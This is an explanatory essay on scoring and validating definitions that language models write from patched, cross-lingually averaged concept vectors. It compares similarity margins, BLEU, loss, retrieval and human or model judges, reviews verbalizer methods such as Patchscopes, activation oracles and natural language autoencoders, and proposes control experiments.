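Averaging the references makes the score depend less on the wording of any one of them. But the score can fail to show that an answer is in the wrong language. If the model responds to an English prompt with a good Italian definition of BOOK, that definition may score nearly as well as an English one.

To see what a correct definition scores, Dumas and colleagues also scored BabelNet's own definitions, choosing one at random for each concept. They left the chosen definition out of the average, because otherwise they would have compared it partly with itself. Suppose BOOK has two reference definitions, whose embeddings have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with each other. Against the average of both, each would score 0.89. Against the other one alone, it scores 0.6. The score for reference definition $k$ is therefore

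$$\cos\left(e(r_{c,k}),\ \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \neq k} e(r_{c,i})\right)$$

This correction puts the dictionary at a slight disadvantage, because an average of several definitions is easier to match than a single one. Suppose two references have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, and a generated definition also has a cosine of 0.6 with each of them. The generated definition scores 0.67 against their average, while the dictionary definition scores 0.6 against the other reference. When a concept has few references, a generated definition can therefore outscore the dictionary without being any better.

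Like any raw similarity, the score needs a baseline. Dumas and colleagues therefore report how similar each definition is, on average, to the definitions of the other concepts in the dataset. Subtracting this from the score gives the similarity margin:

$$m(d,c) = s(d,c) - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c' \neq c} s(d,c')$$

where $N$ is the number of concepts. The paper shows the two similarities side by side and leaves the subtraction to the reader. According to its caption, the right concept is represented by an average embedding and the other concepts by "the embeddings of the definitions". If these are individual definitions, the gap is somewhat too wide, again because averages are easier to match.

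### The baselines

Dumas and colleagues compared the patched model's definitions with four other texts. For BOOK, with English as the target language, they would be:

| Baseline | Text to be scored | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary definition | One of BabelNet's definitions of BOOK | How high a correct definition scores |
| Ordinary prompting | The model's output when the definition prompt ends with "book" | How well the model normally defines the concept |
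| Foreign word | The model's output when the same English prompt ends with "libro" | Whether the model can define a foreign word without a patch |
| Bare word | "book" | How much of the score comes from naming the concept |

The paper calls the foreign-word baseline "word patching", although it changes only the prompt's text, not the model's activations. It is a weak baseline because the model sees the foreign word among English ones. For example, the Italian word for DOG is "cane", which at the end of an English definition prompt can lead the model to define a walking stick. The patched vector for "cane" comes from an Italian prompt, where the meaning is clear. If the patch scores higher than the foreign word, the reason may be this difference in context rather than the averaging.

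The bare word is a check on the score. The word "book" doesn't explain what a book is, so if it scores almost as well as the generated definitions, the score mostly measures whether a text is about books. Reference definitions that contain the word they define would make this problem worse. The notes to the code (Butanium) list a second version of the BabelNet definitions that leaves out any mention of the concept's own words, but they don't specify which version the scoring uses.

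### What Dumas and colleagues found

Dumas and colleagues conclude that patching lets Llama 2 7B write high-quality definitions, "comparable to or better than direct prompting", and that averaging over several languages leads to "slightly better results". They report the same trends for Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The paper presents all the results as bar charts with 95% confidence intervals but no printed values, so it gives no exact figures for the similarity margins or the size of the improvement.

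Matching ordinary prompting is a substantial result, because the model does about as well with a vector that no text would have produced as it does with the word itself. It is less clear why the patch should ever do better, but ambiguity, which also affected some of the EuroLLM translations, may be one reason. If the dataset's concept for "spring" is the metal coil, a model prompted with the English word may define the season instead. Using a vector from the Italian "molla", which means only the coil, avoids this mistake.

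The claim about several languages needs a comparison with one language, and the paper's list of baselines does not include a patch from a single language's activation. The foreign word comes closest, but it differs from the average in more than the number of languages. Several of the averages also cover fewer languages than one might expect. For Aya and Gemma, the sources were:

| Model and language of the definition | Words in the definition prompts | Words in the translation prompts |
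|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B, English | French, German | Spanish |
| Aya 23 8B, French | Korean, Japanese, Estonian, Finnish | English |
| Aya 23 8B, Chinese | Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian, Korean | German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish, Russian |
| Gemma 2 2B, English | Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian | not stated |
| Gemma 2 2B, French | Spanish, German | Italian |
| Gemma 2 2B, Estonian | English, French, Chinese, German | Hindi |

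With the three runs on Llama 2, this makes nine runs. Five of them share the weakness of Llama 2's French run, in which all the translation prompts for a concept contain a word from the same language. The averages from definition prompts don't have this weakness, because each covers two to five languages.

The confidence intervals are also a poor guide to small differences between methods, because they don't account for both methods defining the same concepts, some of which are harder for both. Intervals for the per-concept differences in score would show whether "slightly better" is more than chance. Suppose a run covers 200 concepts and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. The interval around each mean is then about 0.02 either way, so two methods that differ by 0.02 have overlapping intervals. If the per-concept differences have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the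 interval around their mean is about 0.007 either way, and a gap of 0.02 is clear.

Scores in different target languages are not directly comparable either. *Multilingual Definition Modeling* (2025) tested models on a Spanish dictionary and found that they scored better on every metric with English instructions than with Spanish ones. If Gemma scores lower in Estonian than in English, it may just be worse at following Estonian prompts.

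### Testing the score on a lemon

Suppose the right concept is LEMON and the dataset also contains ORANGE, APPLE and 197 unrelated concepts. The table gives invented similarities for four possible outputs. Each output has a similarity of 0.10 to every unrelated concept.

| Output | LEMON | ORANGE | APPLE | Margin over ORANGE and APPLE | Margin over all 199 others | LEMON first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
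| a sour yellow citrus fruit | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.70 | yes |
| a sour blue citrus fruit | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.67 | yes |
| lemon | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.64 | yes |
| a fruit | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.03 | 0.47 | no |

For the first output, the margin over the two other fruits is 0.80 minus the average of 0.62 and 0.48, which is 0.25.

The margin for the vague answer "a fruit" depends heavily on which other concepts it is compared with. Against ORANGE and APPLE, the margin is slightly negative, as it should be, because the phrase fits all three concepts equally well. Against the whole dataset, it is 0.47, which looks like a success. But most of the 199 other concepts have nothing to do with fruit, so a text only has to be about fruit to get a large margin. Dumas and colleagues report a comparison of this second kind. A large gap there can show that a definition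 is on the right topic, but not that it picks out the right concept.

The bare word does better than the real definition when the competitors are similar. "Lemon" is closely tied to LEMON, while "citrus" also brings a definition closer to ORANGE. A wrong colour lowers the score by only 0.03, because most of the text is still correct and the embedding summarises the whole text in one vector.

People would rank these answers differently. *VCDM* (2020), a paper on a system for generating definitions, uses a five-point scale from earlier work. A definition gets 1 point if it is completely wrong or just repeats the word, 2 if it has the right topic but wrong information, and 3 if it is correct but incomplete. On this scale, "lemon" would get 1, the blue citrus fruit 2, and "a fruit" 3, even though "a fruit" has the lowest similarity of the three.

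These weaknesses affect the claim that patching is comparable to prompting, because two sets of definitions could have the same average similarity even if one contained more false details or more vague categories.

### Scores based on shared words

Researchers had trouble scoring generated definitions long before anyone asked a language model to define a patched vector. In *Definition Modeling* (2016), Noraset, Liang and colleagues introduced the task of generating a dictionary definition from a word's embedding, hoping the definitions would reveal what the embeddings contained. They trained a small network on definitions of about 20,000 common English words and tested it on other words. The embeddings came from Word2Vec, which learns one vector per word from the contexts where it occurs.

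One of their measures was BLEU, a score from machine translation. It counts how many sequences of one to four words a text shares with a reference. Noraset and colleagues used two dictionaries, WordNet and GCIDE, and included some informative comparisons. (The two columns are not comparable with each other.)

| Text to be scored | BLEU against GCIDE | BLEU against WordNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct definition from the other dictionary | 27.90 | 21.15 |
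| Definition of the word with the nearest embedding | 29.56 | 21.42 |
| Definition from one of the best models | 31.12 | 24.11 |
| Definition from the same kind of model, trained with random embeddings | 22.09 | 20.05 |

BLEU depends heavily on style, and each dictionary has its own style, so a correct definition from the other dictionary scored lower than the definition of a different word. For "feminine", the nearest word's definition described a gender that refers chiefly to males. Against WordNet, a correct definition scored only about one point higher than the output of a model whose embeddings contained no information about meaning.

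*Semeval-2022 Task 1* (Mickus, van Deemter and colleagues, 2022) describes CODWOE, an international competition that tested the same idea in five languages. The organisers gave the teams several kinds of embedding, including one that encoded only a word's spelling. The organisers' English systems had BLEU scores of 0.026 with the spelling embeddings and 0.030 with Word2Vec-style embeddings, which encode meaning. The teams' results showed no clear difference between the two kinds either. If definitions reveal what an embedding contains, the spelling embeddings should have led to much worse definitions. One team found that the meaningless gloss ", or ." had one of the highest BLEU scores in some languages. Another team read 200 of its system's definitions and judged 52% irrelevant and 23.5% under-specified.

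Mickus and colleagues questioned whether generated definitions are a good way to evaluate embeddings. Their systems were far weaker than Llama 2, since the teams had to train them from scratch on about 44,000 definitions per language. But the objection to BLEU applies to stronger systems too. *Vec2Gloss* (2023), which generated Chinese definitions, raises the same objection to BLEU and a related score, because a definition with any given score might be either unintelligible or a good paraphrase.

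The obvious remedy is to compare meanings through embeddings, as Dumas and colleagues did. *Multitasking Framework for Unsupervised Simple Definition Generation* (2022) had already used the same software toolkit to compute the cosine between generated and reference definitions, but alongside BLEU and ratings by three native speakers. Mickus and colleagues were wary of embedding-based scores because they doubted that a neural network trained on text would help much in studying the meaning of another network's text. The two networks may make the same mistakes. If both the language model and the sentence model represent SPOON and FORK almost identically, a definition that confuses them will still get a high score.

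*Adapting Definition Modeling for New Languages* (2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of Belarusian definitions. Scores from neural networks usually agreed with people better than scores based on shared words or characters. But chrF++, the character-based score mentioned earlier for sentence translation, was remarkably good at measuring how informative a definition was. BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings, was not among the most suitable scores. A score that works for translation may therefore work badly for definitions, and the sentence model's cosine also needs to be checked against human judgement.

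### Loss on the reference definitions

Another approach avoids judging the model's own wording. The researcher inserts the vector for BOOK, feeds the model a dictionary definition of BOOK one token at a time, and records how probable the model finds each token. For a reference definition with tokens $r_1$ to $r_T$, the loss is

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(r_t \mid r_{<t}, \text{patched prompt})$$

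A lower loss means that the model assigns the definition a higher probability. Papers often report the loss as perplexity, $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 50 means that predicting each token is, on average, as uncertain as picking from 50 equally likely tokens. Noraset and colleagues got a perplexity of 48.2 with their best model and 100.4 with random embeddings. Perplexity separated the two much more clearly than BLEU did.

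A vague vector does poorly on this test. If it conveys only that the concept is a fruit, it may make "fruit" likely, but not "sour" or "yellow". But the loss also depends on phrasing. A model that gives "printed pages" a high probability will give "sheets fastened along one side" a low one, although both are correct. Dumas and colleagues also measured the loss but left it out of their main analysis because it seemed less fine-grained and more sensitive to syntax than to meaning.

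Comparing two vectors on the same definition removes much of this problem. Take the reference "a set of printed pages" and suppose the model gives its words these invented probabilities:

| Vector inserted | a | set | of | printed | pages | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOOK | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.04 |
| LEMON | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 2.60 |

The words "a" and "of" add the same amount to both losses, so they don't affect the difference of 1.56. Over two thirds of the difference comes from "printed". The reduction of 1.56 shows that the BOOK vector makes this definition much more likely than the LEMON vector does, whereas a loss of 1.04 would be hard to interpret by itself.

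The loss still measures what the model could plausibly write, but the definition it actually writes may be worse, for example if it starts badly and continues in the same direction.

### Retrieving the right concept

One can also ask whether a definition is good enough to identify the concept among all the others. The CODWOE organisers used a measure of this kind for the opposite task, in which a system reads a definition and reconstructs the word's embedding. They counted how many other words' embeddings were closer to the reconstruction than the right one. Applied to generated definitions, the measure becomes

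$$R(d,c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c' \neq c} \mathbb{1}\left[s(d,c') > s(d,c)\right]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 when another concept's references are closer to the definition than the right concept's, and 0 otherwise. A sum of 0 means the right concept comes first.

In the invented example, two of the 199 other concepts are closer to "a fruit" than LEMON is, so $R$ is 2/200, or 0.01. This looks nearly perfect for the same reason the margin over the whole dataset did. The share of definitions for which the right concept comes first is a stricter measure, because "a fruit" counts as a failure. With 200 concepts, a random guess would succeed 0.5% of the time. Using a set of close competitors for each concept, such as ORANGE and APPLE for LEMON, would make the test even more demanding.

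Retrieval can also work without a sentence model. Noraset and colleagues took a definition and ranked the test words by the probability their models gave the definition when conditioned on each word. The best model ranked the right word first in 30.8% of cases and among the first ten in 60.8%. They also ranked definitions for a given word. A researcher could do the same in the patching experiment by inserting the vector for BOOK, computing the loss on the reference definitions of all the concepts, and checking whether the definitions of BOOK have the lowest loss. Some definitions are easy to predict whatever the vector, so before ranking the definitions, the researcher should compare each loss with the average loss on that definition over all the vectors.

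If the ranking uses the model's generated texts, an output that is just the word itself still passes, as it does in the invented table. A simple filter can catch outputs that only repeat the word or define it in terms of itself. *Adapting Definition Modeling for New Languages* reports the proportion of such circular definitions separately. No ranking catches the blue citrus fruit definition, because it is still closer to LEMON than to anything else.

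### Human and model judges

Someone has to read the definitions to find false details. Noraset and colleagues asked six people to rank four definitions for each of 50 words. The dictionary's own definition ranked first 58.3% of the time, the full model's 18.7%, the definition of the nearest word 16.3%, and a simpler model's 6.8%. The readers clearly preferred human definitions of the right word, whereas BLEU scores had not favored such definitions when the two dictionaries differed in style.

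Their analysis of errors is also useful for patched definitions. Of 200 generated definitions, 140 had some fault. Among these, 30% were under-specified, like "a person who is a member of a ship" for "captain". Another 8.6% expressed the opposite meaning, such as "not directed to the center" for "inward". An embedding-based score could easily be high despite such a reversal, since the definition has the right topic and nearly all the right words.

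Human ratings are slow to collect, so recent studies also use language models as judges. *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (2025) argues that surface similarity easily distorts the usual scores, which do not directly measure whether the meaning is right. It therefore uses both people and language models to judge how faithfully a definition captures the accepted meaning.

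*Towards Automated Lexicography* (2026) measured how well such judges agree with people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote definitions for a Japanese learner's dictionary, and four native speakers scored them on four criteria, following detailed guidelines. The study used Kendall's tau, which compares how two judges order each pair of items. Tau is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if they always disagree. Without ties, a tau of 0.67 means they order about 84% of pairs the same way. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement with human scores across the study's five comparisons.

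| Judge or score | Lowest tau | Highest tau |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 0.468 | 0.919 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.256 | 0.919 |
| Another human | 0.465 | 0.838 |
| BLEU (two variants) | 0.015 | 0.312 |
| BERTScore (six variants) | −0.113 | 0.329 |

In four of the five comparisons, GPT 5.5 agreed with the human scores more closely than the humans agreed with one another. BLEU and BERTScore agreed with the human scores much less in all five. This is good evidence that a strong model with clear instructions can replace some human scoring, but the conditions differ from those of the patching experiment. GPT-4o writes fluent definitions, so the judges were mostly distinguishing good definitions from better ones. A patched Llama 2 7B may produce stranger errors, such as a definition that begins by describing BOOK and ends by describing LEMON. The study also did not test the cosine similarity between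 sentence embeddings, which might do better than BERTScore.

The researchers also asked their annotators to report faulty references, such as those that omit a common sense of the word. BabelNet's definitions need the same check, because a judge who relies on a bad reference will mark a good definition as wrong. A few readers could check the definitions of the 200 everyday concepts in an afternoon. They could then rate the patched, prompted and dictionary definitions in random order without knowing which was which. If they recorded separately whether each definition described the right concept, included false details or left details out, the results would show whether patched definitions are as accurate as prompted ones or only match them in identifying the concept.

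## Checking that the definition comes from the vector

When the model defines BOOK accurately, the facts in the definition, such as that books have pages, may come from the mean concept vectors. Alternatively, the vectors may only identify the word, and the facts may come from the model's weights.

Picking one concept out of 200 takes only $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits of information, so eight yes-or-no answers are enough. If the model already knows the concept's definition, it can produce the definition from those answers, however long the definition is. The vector could therefore identify the concept without containing its definition.

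### Why identifying the word is enough

In the definition experiment by Dumas and colleagues, the same model supplies the vectors and writes the definition, so any information about books available to it when it processes "libro" is also available when it writes.

The patch also covers every layer. The tokens of the definition can get information about the word only from the activations at the word's position. In the patched run, the activations for "book" at each layer are replaced by the average of those for "libro", "kirja" and "책" at the same layer. If the averages are close enough to the activations they replace, the model writes its usual definition. That alone would explain why the patched definitions scored about as well as the prompted ones.

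Patching every layer also makes it unclear where the facts in the definition come from. The model may add facts about books to the word's own position in the middle layers, and the patch would then include them. Or it may recall the facts at later positions, using only the word's identity. The patch includes vectors from both early and late layers, so we would expect the same definition either way.

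A naming test would help distinguish these explanations. Dumas and colleagues took vectors from the end of a German-to-Italian prompt and inserted them into a prompt that only repeats words. From layer 16 onwards, the model produced the Italian word for the source concept. One could insert the mean concept vectors into the same prompt and compare the results with the definitions for each concept. If the model defined only the concepts it could also name, the definitions would probably depend on identifying the word. If it accurately defined concepts it could not name, that would suggest that the vectors themselves carry some of the content of the definitions.

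A definition that identifies the concept is enough to show that the average is usable, but not to support the stronger claim that the definition describes what the vector contains. People who use such descriptions to inspect models need this stronger claim to hold, and most of the relevant evidence comes from tests of their methods.

### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether a description of an activation reveals anything that the input text would not. They used six fact-extraction tasks from earlier work. In one, the model reads a text that mentions a country, such as the United States, and the verbalizer has to name its currency. In the other five, the verbalizer has to name the country a dish comes from, an athlete's sport, an athlete's position, the company behind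 a product, or a star's constellation.

The first method tested, Patchscopes, inserts a single activation into an untrained verbalizer. The second, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations and then gives it the activations of all the tokens. For comparison, the same model received the original text and the question, but no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

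| Average accuracy over six tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The scoring even favoured Patchscopes. The researchers inserted each activation at every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted a success if any of the outputs contained the answer, whereas the text-only model had one attempt.

These tasks therefore cannot show that a verbalizer extracts anything beyond the input text. It probably does extract some information about the subject, since a score of 0.38 from one vector would be hard to reach otherwise.

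Li and colleagues then tested whether the text could be recovered from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15, and gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama. With the activations of all the tokens, the average accuracy was 0.64, the same as with the original text, and LIT scored 0.61 from the same layer. With a single activation, the best-known method, reconstruction by an older and smaller model called T5, scored about 0.3. Patchscopes scored about 0.1 when it too was limited to one source layer and one target layer. A verbalizer could therefore succeed on these tasks by recovering the words and answering from its own knowledge.

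### When the two models know different things

Li and colleagues separated the knowledge of the two models by training Llama 3.1 8B on biographies of invented people and using a verbalizer that had not been trained on them. In one version, both the names and the attributes were invented. The trained model learned the facts, but Patchscopes and LIT scored 0.00 on all six attributes.

In another version, the attributes were real but shuffled, so a person's name gave no clue to their country or favourite food. Accuracy was again low. The verbalizer's answers were closer to the attributes that would have suited the names than to those the other model had learned, which suggests that the verbalizer was guessing from the names.

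The researchers also ran the reverse test, in which the verbalizer had learned the invented biographies and the model supplying the activations had not. A verbalizer that only reported what was in the activations would have scored zero. Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50 on the six attributes, and LIT between 0.12 and 0.45. Guessing may account for part of this, because this verbalizer's training data had at most ten possible values for each attribute, and Patchscopes could try once per layer. But the test shows that a verbalizer can correctly report facts the other model had not learned.

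The zero scores may understate what trained verbalizers can do. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks and built their own version of the shuffled biographies. (Clément Dumas, the first author of the averaging study, is a coauthor.) Their verbalizers answered about 14% of the questions correctly for three open models, compared with about 5% without training, and 35% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The verbalizers had not learned the biographies, so some of the knowledge must have come through the activations. Their scores may have stayed low partly because of the models that had learned the biographies, which answered over 80% of open questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

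### What carries over to common nouns

Llama 2 7B can define "book" from the word alone. The prompting baseline in the definition experiment is equivalent to Li's text-only condition, and it scored about as well as the patch. A good definition of BOOK is therefore no evidence that the vector contains the facts in that definition. This problem is probably worse for common nouns than it was for the facts about athletes and stars, because the definitions of common nouns are more familiar.

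The reconstruction result is a less serious problem for the averaging experiment. Someone inspecting a model gains little by recovering the input, because they already have the text. But the average of "libro", "kirja" and "책" didn't come from any single text, so a model that gets from it to the right word has done what the experiment tests for.

The accuracy figures don't carry over, because Li and colleagues patched one layer at a time, while Dumas and colleagues patched all of them, which should transfer a word's identity more reliably. The tests with mismatched knowledge also have no counterpart when one model plays both roles. To create one, an experimenter would have to give the source run information that is not in the model's weights, which the prompt can supply.

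### The purple broccoli

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, ran this check with colours. Their source prompt was a sentence such as "Here is a purple broccoli." They inserted the activations for "broccoli" in place of "x" in a question of the form "The color of x is green or purple?", and the model answered "green".

The researchers compared nouns for which a model strongly expects one colour with nouns for which it has no clear preference. Across four models, answers agreed with the source sentence 18.84% less often on average for the nouns with an expected colour, with drops ranging from 11.84% to 28.47%. On those nouns, the chat version of Llama 2 7B gave the colour from the sentence 37.05% of the time, while choosing at random would give 50%. When the prompt listed other nouns with their colours instead of offering a choice, the share fell to 5.42%. Part of that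 drop comes from the open format, in which the model can name any colour or none. But the definition prompts also use this format, a list of examples with an open ending.

A vector for "broccoli" can therefore identify the vegetable well enough for the model to recall its usual colour, while the information that was specific to this broccoli has no effect on the answer. The information may still be there. The researchers' proposed correction, called BALOR, tries to bring it out by comparing the patched prompt with an unpatched one that contains the word itself ("The color of broccoli is green or purple?"). If $l$ stands for the logits with the patch and $l^*$ for the logits of the unpatched prompt, the corrected probabilities are

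$$p = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,l - \alpha\, l^*\big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Take some invented logits:

| | green | purple |
|---|---|---|
| With the patch | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Without the patch | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Corrected, with $\alpha = 1$ | 4.5 | 6.0 |

With the patch alone, green has a probability of 73% and purple 27%. But the patch raised purple's score by 2 and lowered green's by 0.5. The correction doubles these changes, which raises purple's probability to 82%.

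For Llama 2 7B, BALOR raised the share of answers that agreed with the sentence from 37.05% to 49.39% with a choice of two colours, and from 5.42% to 52.10% with a list of examples. These gains are hard to interpret because the right answer in the test is always the less expected one, so a correction that merely pushed the model away from the expected answer would also score well. Testing sentences where the expected answer is right, such as ones about green broccoli, would show whether the gains come from the vector or only from that push.

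The comparison behind BALOR is useful for definitions even without the correction. An experimenter can insert the mean concept vector for BOOK and compare the resulting logits with those from an ordinary prompt that ends with "book". If the vector only identifies the word, the two sets should be nearly equal. Larger differences might come from information in the vector that the English word lacks, such as the sense of an ambiguous word, or from damage done by the patch.

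### Reading the vector without a prompt

A verbalizer that writes whole sentences can add plausible details of its own. A lens avoids this because it does not generate text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-lens refines the logit lens, which ignores the effect of the later layers.

The J-lens first estimates what the later layers do. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in an activation at layer $\ell$ changes the final activations at that position and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gives one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. For an activation $h$, the lens then computes

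$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big)$$

where norm rescales the vector and $W_U$ converts it into a score for every token. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later, on average over many contexts.

The lens can read vectors that do not come from a single run. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to find which tokens a direction in the activations promotes. Applied to the mean concept vector for BOOK, it would show whether "book" ranks high, and in which languages. It would be less useful for telling whether the vector only identifies the concept or also contains facts about it. If "pages" also ranked high, the vector could contain a fact about books, or the model could just often write about pages after BOOK appears in its activations.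 The lens also reads only single tokens, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### Scoring candidates against the activation

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* extends the J-lens to phrases with a method called Concept Lens. This method uses separate steps to find a description and check that it fits, while Patchscopes does both at once.

1. **Propose.** The J-lens supplies tokens that might begin the name of a concept, such as "black". The model completes each of them with the original text in view, which produces candidates like "black hole".
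2. **Score.** Each candidate goes into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember a concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The researchers take the activations from the sentence about Paris, subtract what is there whatever the concept, and average the rest. They then measure how closely the result matches the activation they want to read.

The score does not depend on how likely the model was to write the phrase, so a phrase gains no advantage from being familiar.

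The researchers tested the method on 2,400 incomplete sentences and five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Completing each sentence required a concept that the sentence did not name. For example, the model has to identify a black hole from a description before it can answer "event horizon". The J-lens ranked the right concept in its top ten at some layer for 36.6% of the sentences, and a later variant called the R-lens did so for 54.5%. An existing method with a fixed list of concepts reached 21.7%. When the researchers manually added the right concept to the candidates, the figure rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, so most failures occurred because the right concept was not among the candidates.

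They also tested whether the vectors they derived for the candidates affect the model's answers. They paired each sentence with the same kind of question about a different concept. They then removed the direction for the first sentence's concept from its activations and added the direction for the partner's concept. The table gives the range over the five models and both lenses, except for the random directions, which have one result per model.

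| Change to the activations | Partner's answer enters the top ten | Partner's answer enters and the original answer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Remove own concept, add partner's | 27.6–60.9% | 15.7–59.4% |
| Only add partner's | 20.1–58.3% | 6.8–54.9% |
| Only remove own | 3.7–5.4% | 0.9–1.7% |
| Add a random direction of equal size | 1.7–4.8% | 0.8–1.6% |

The last row matters most here. A disturbance of the same size does not produce the partner's answer, so the effect depends on the direction.

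The same scoring could rank definitions. An experimenter could put "printed pages bound together" and "a sour yellow fruit" into the fixed prompt and see which comes closer to the mean concept vector for BOOK. But the model may itself compute a representation of BOOK when it processes "printed pages bound together". The phrase would then match even a vector that only identifies the word, so a high score would confirm that the vector represents BOOK but not that it encodes the details in the definition.

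### Verbalizers trained for the task

An untrained verbalizer may fail even when the activation contains the information, because it has never had to process an activation in the middle of a prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes training as a remedy. Karvonen and colleagues trained verbalizers, called activation oracles, on about a million examples. The tasks were answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

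One test used models whose outputs hint at a secret word but never include it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The oracles could also interpret the difference between two models' activations, although they weren't trained on such differences. This is some reason to think they might work on averages, which are artificial vectors too.

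However, Karvonen and colleagues report that activation oracles are often wrong and usually give an answer even with little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating how far to trust an oracle's answers. If the possible answers are known, having the oracle score each one works best. If the oracle writes freely, the most reliable measure is how often twenty sampled answers agree. Both methods suit the definition experiment, which has a known list of 200 concepts. But a model that wrote "object found in the home" for every vector would also give twenty matching answers, so agreement is informative only alongside a check that the answer changes with the vector.

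Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, have a different kind of built-in check. A verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

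This score has the same weakness as an accurate definition of BOOK. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score "compares vectors rather than claims". Suppose the verbalizer describes the vector for BOOK as "printed pages, always bound in blue leather". The reconstructor can still identify the vector as the one for BOOK, so the false detail lowers the score little or not at all.

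According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the original study found that the descriptions contain false claims about the input text, and that further training does not make these less frequent. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training makes the descriptions better at predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Chen's alternative rewards a description for narrowing down the range of possible activations rather than for reproducing one of them. It kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that long training can also worsen results on some tests of whether the descriptions reveal what a model knows or conceals.

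A trained verbalizer would test something different from what the averaging study tests. It could show that the average contains information about BOOK, but its training might have taught it to extract information that Llama 2 itself never uses.

### Controls for the definition experiment

Five controls would show how much of a definition comes from the vector. In each case, the prompt ends with "lemon", and the goal is to explain the definition the model writes when it receives the vectors for BOOK.

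| Control | Expected if the BOOK vectors matter | What a different result would mean | Reported for definitions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | A definition of a lemon | If it scores well as a definition of BOOK, the score cannot tell the concepts apart | No |
| Another concept's vectors, such as CHAIR | A definition of a chair | If the text stays the same, it comes from the prompt | Indirectly |
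| The mean of all concepts | A vague phrase, such as "object found in the home" | If it scores almost as well as the BOOK definition, the examples and the features common to all words explain most of the score | No |
| A random vector of equal length at each layer | Nonsense, or a definition unrelated to books | A definition of a lemon would mean that LEMON reached the later tokens by another route | No |
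| "Book" with an unusual meaning, such as a kind of boat, explained in the source prompt | A boat if the vectors carry content from the context, printed pages if they only identify the word | A mixture of the two would mean that the familiar meaning competes with the new one | No |

Dumas and colleagues do have an unpatched baseline, but its prompt ends with "book" rather than "lemon".

Their comparison with the definitions of other concepts does much of the work of the second control. Suppose the model ignored the vectors and wrote the same text $t$ every time. Averaged over all $N$ concepts, its similarity to the right concept would be

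$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c} s(t,c)$$

and its similarity to the wrong ones would average out to exactly the same number, because each concept is the right one once and a wrong one $N-1$ times. The similarity margin would be zero. A clear positive margin over the whole set therefore shows that the definitions depend on which vectors go in.

A vague answer such as "a fruit" can also have a large margin, so a stricter version of the third control would help. For LEMON, the experimenter could insert the mean of the other fruits' vectors. If the vectors for LEMON produced no better definition of a lemon than this mean did, they would be supplying little more than the category.

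The random vector is the weakest of the five controls. It is unlike anything the model computes from text, so almost any real word's vector would do better. The mean of all concepts is a fairer comparison because it keeps what the vectors have in common, including the information that this position holds a noun in quotation marks.

Only the test with the unusual meaning can distinguish a vector that carries a word's definition from one that only identifies the word. The source prompt would explain the new meaning and then use the word again. The experimenter would take the activation from this later use, because an activation cannot reflect text that comes after it. She would also have to check that the model defines the word as a boat when the explanation is in its prompt. Otherwise, if the model defined the word as printed pages in the test, the reason might only be that it had not picked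 up the new meaning.

An invented word would make the test cleaner because the model could not have learned a definition for it in training. The experimenter could explain in separate Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean prompts that "florp" is a small blue boat, average the activations for "florp", and insert the average into the English definition prompt. If the model wrote "small blue boat", that content must have been in the vectors and survived the averaging.

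## Checking whether the languages share one concept

If averaging the vectors for "Buch", "boek", "书", "libro" and "книга" works, the model can use a blend of the five, but this does not show what they have in common. There are at least three explanations for why the blend works.

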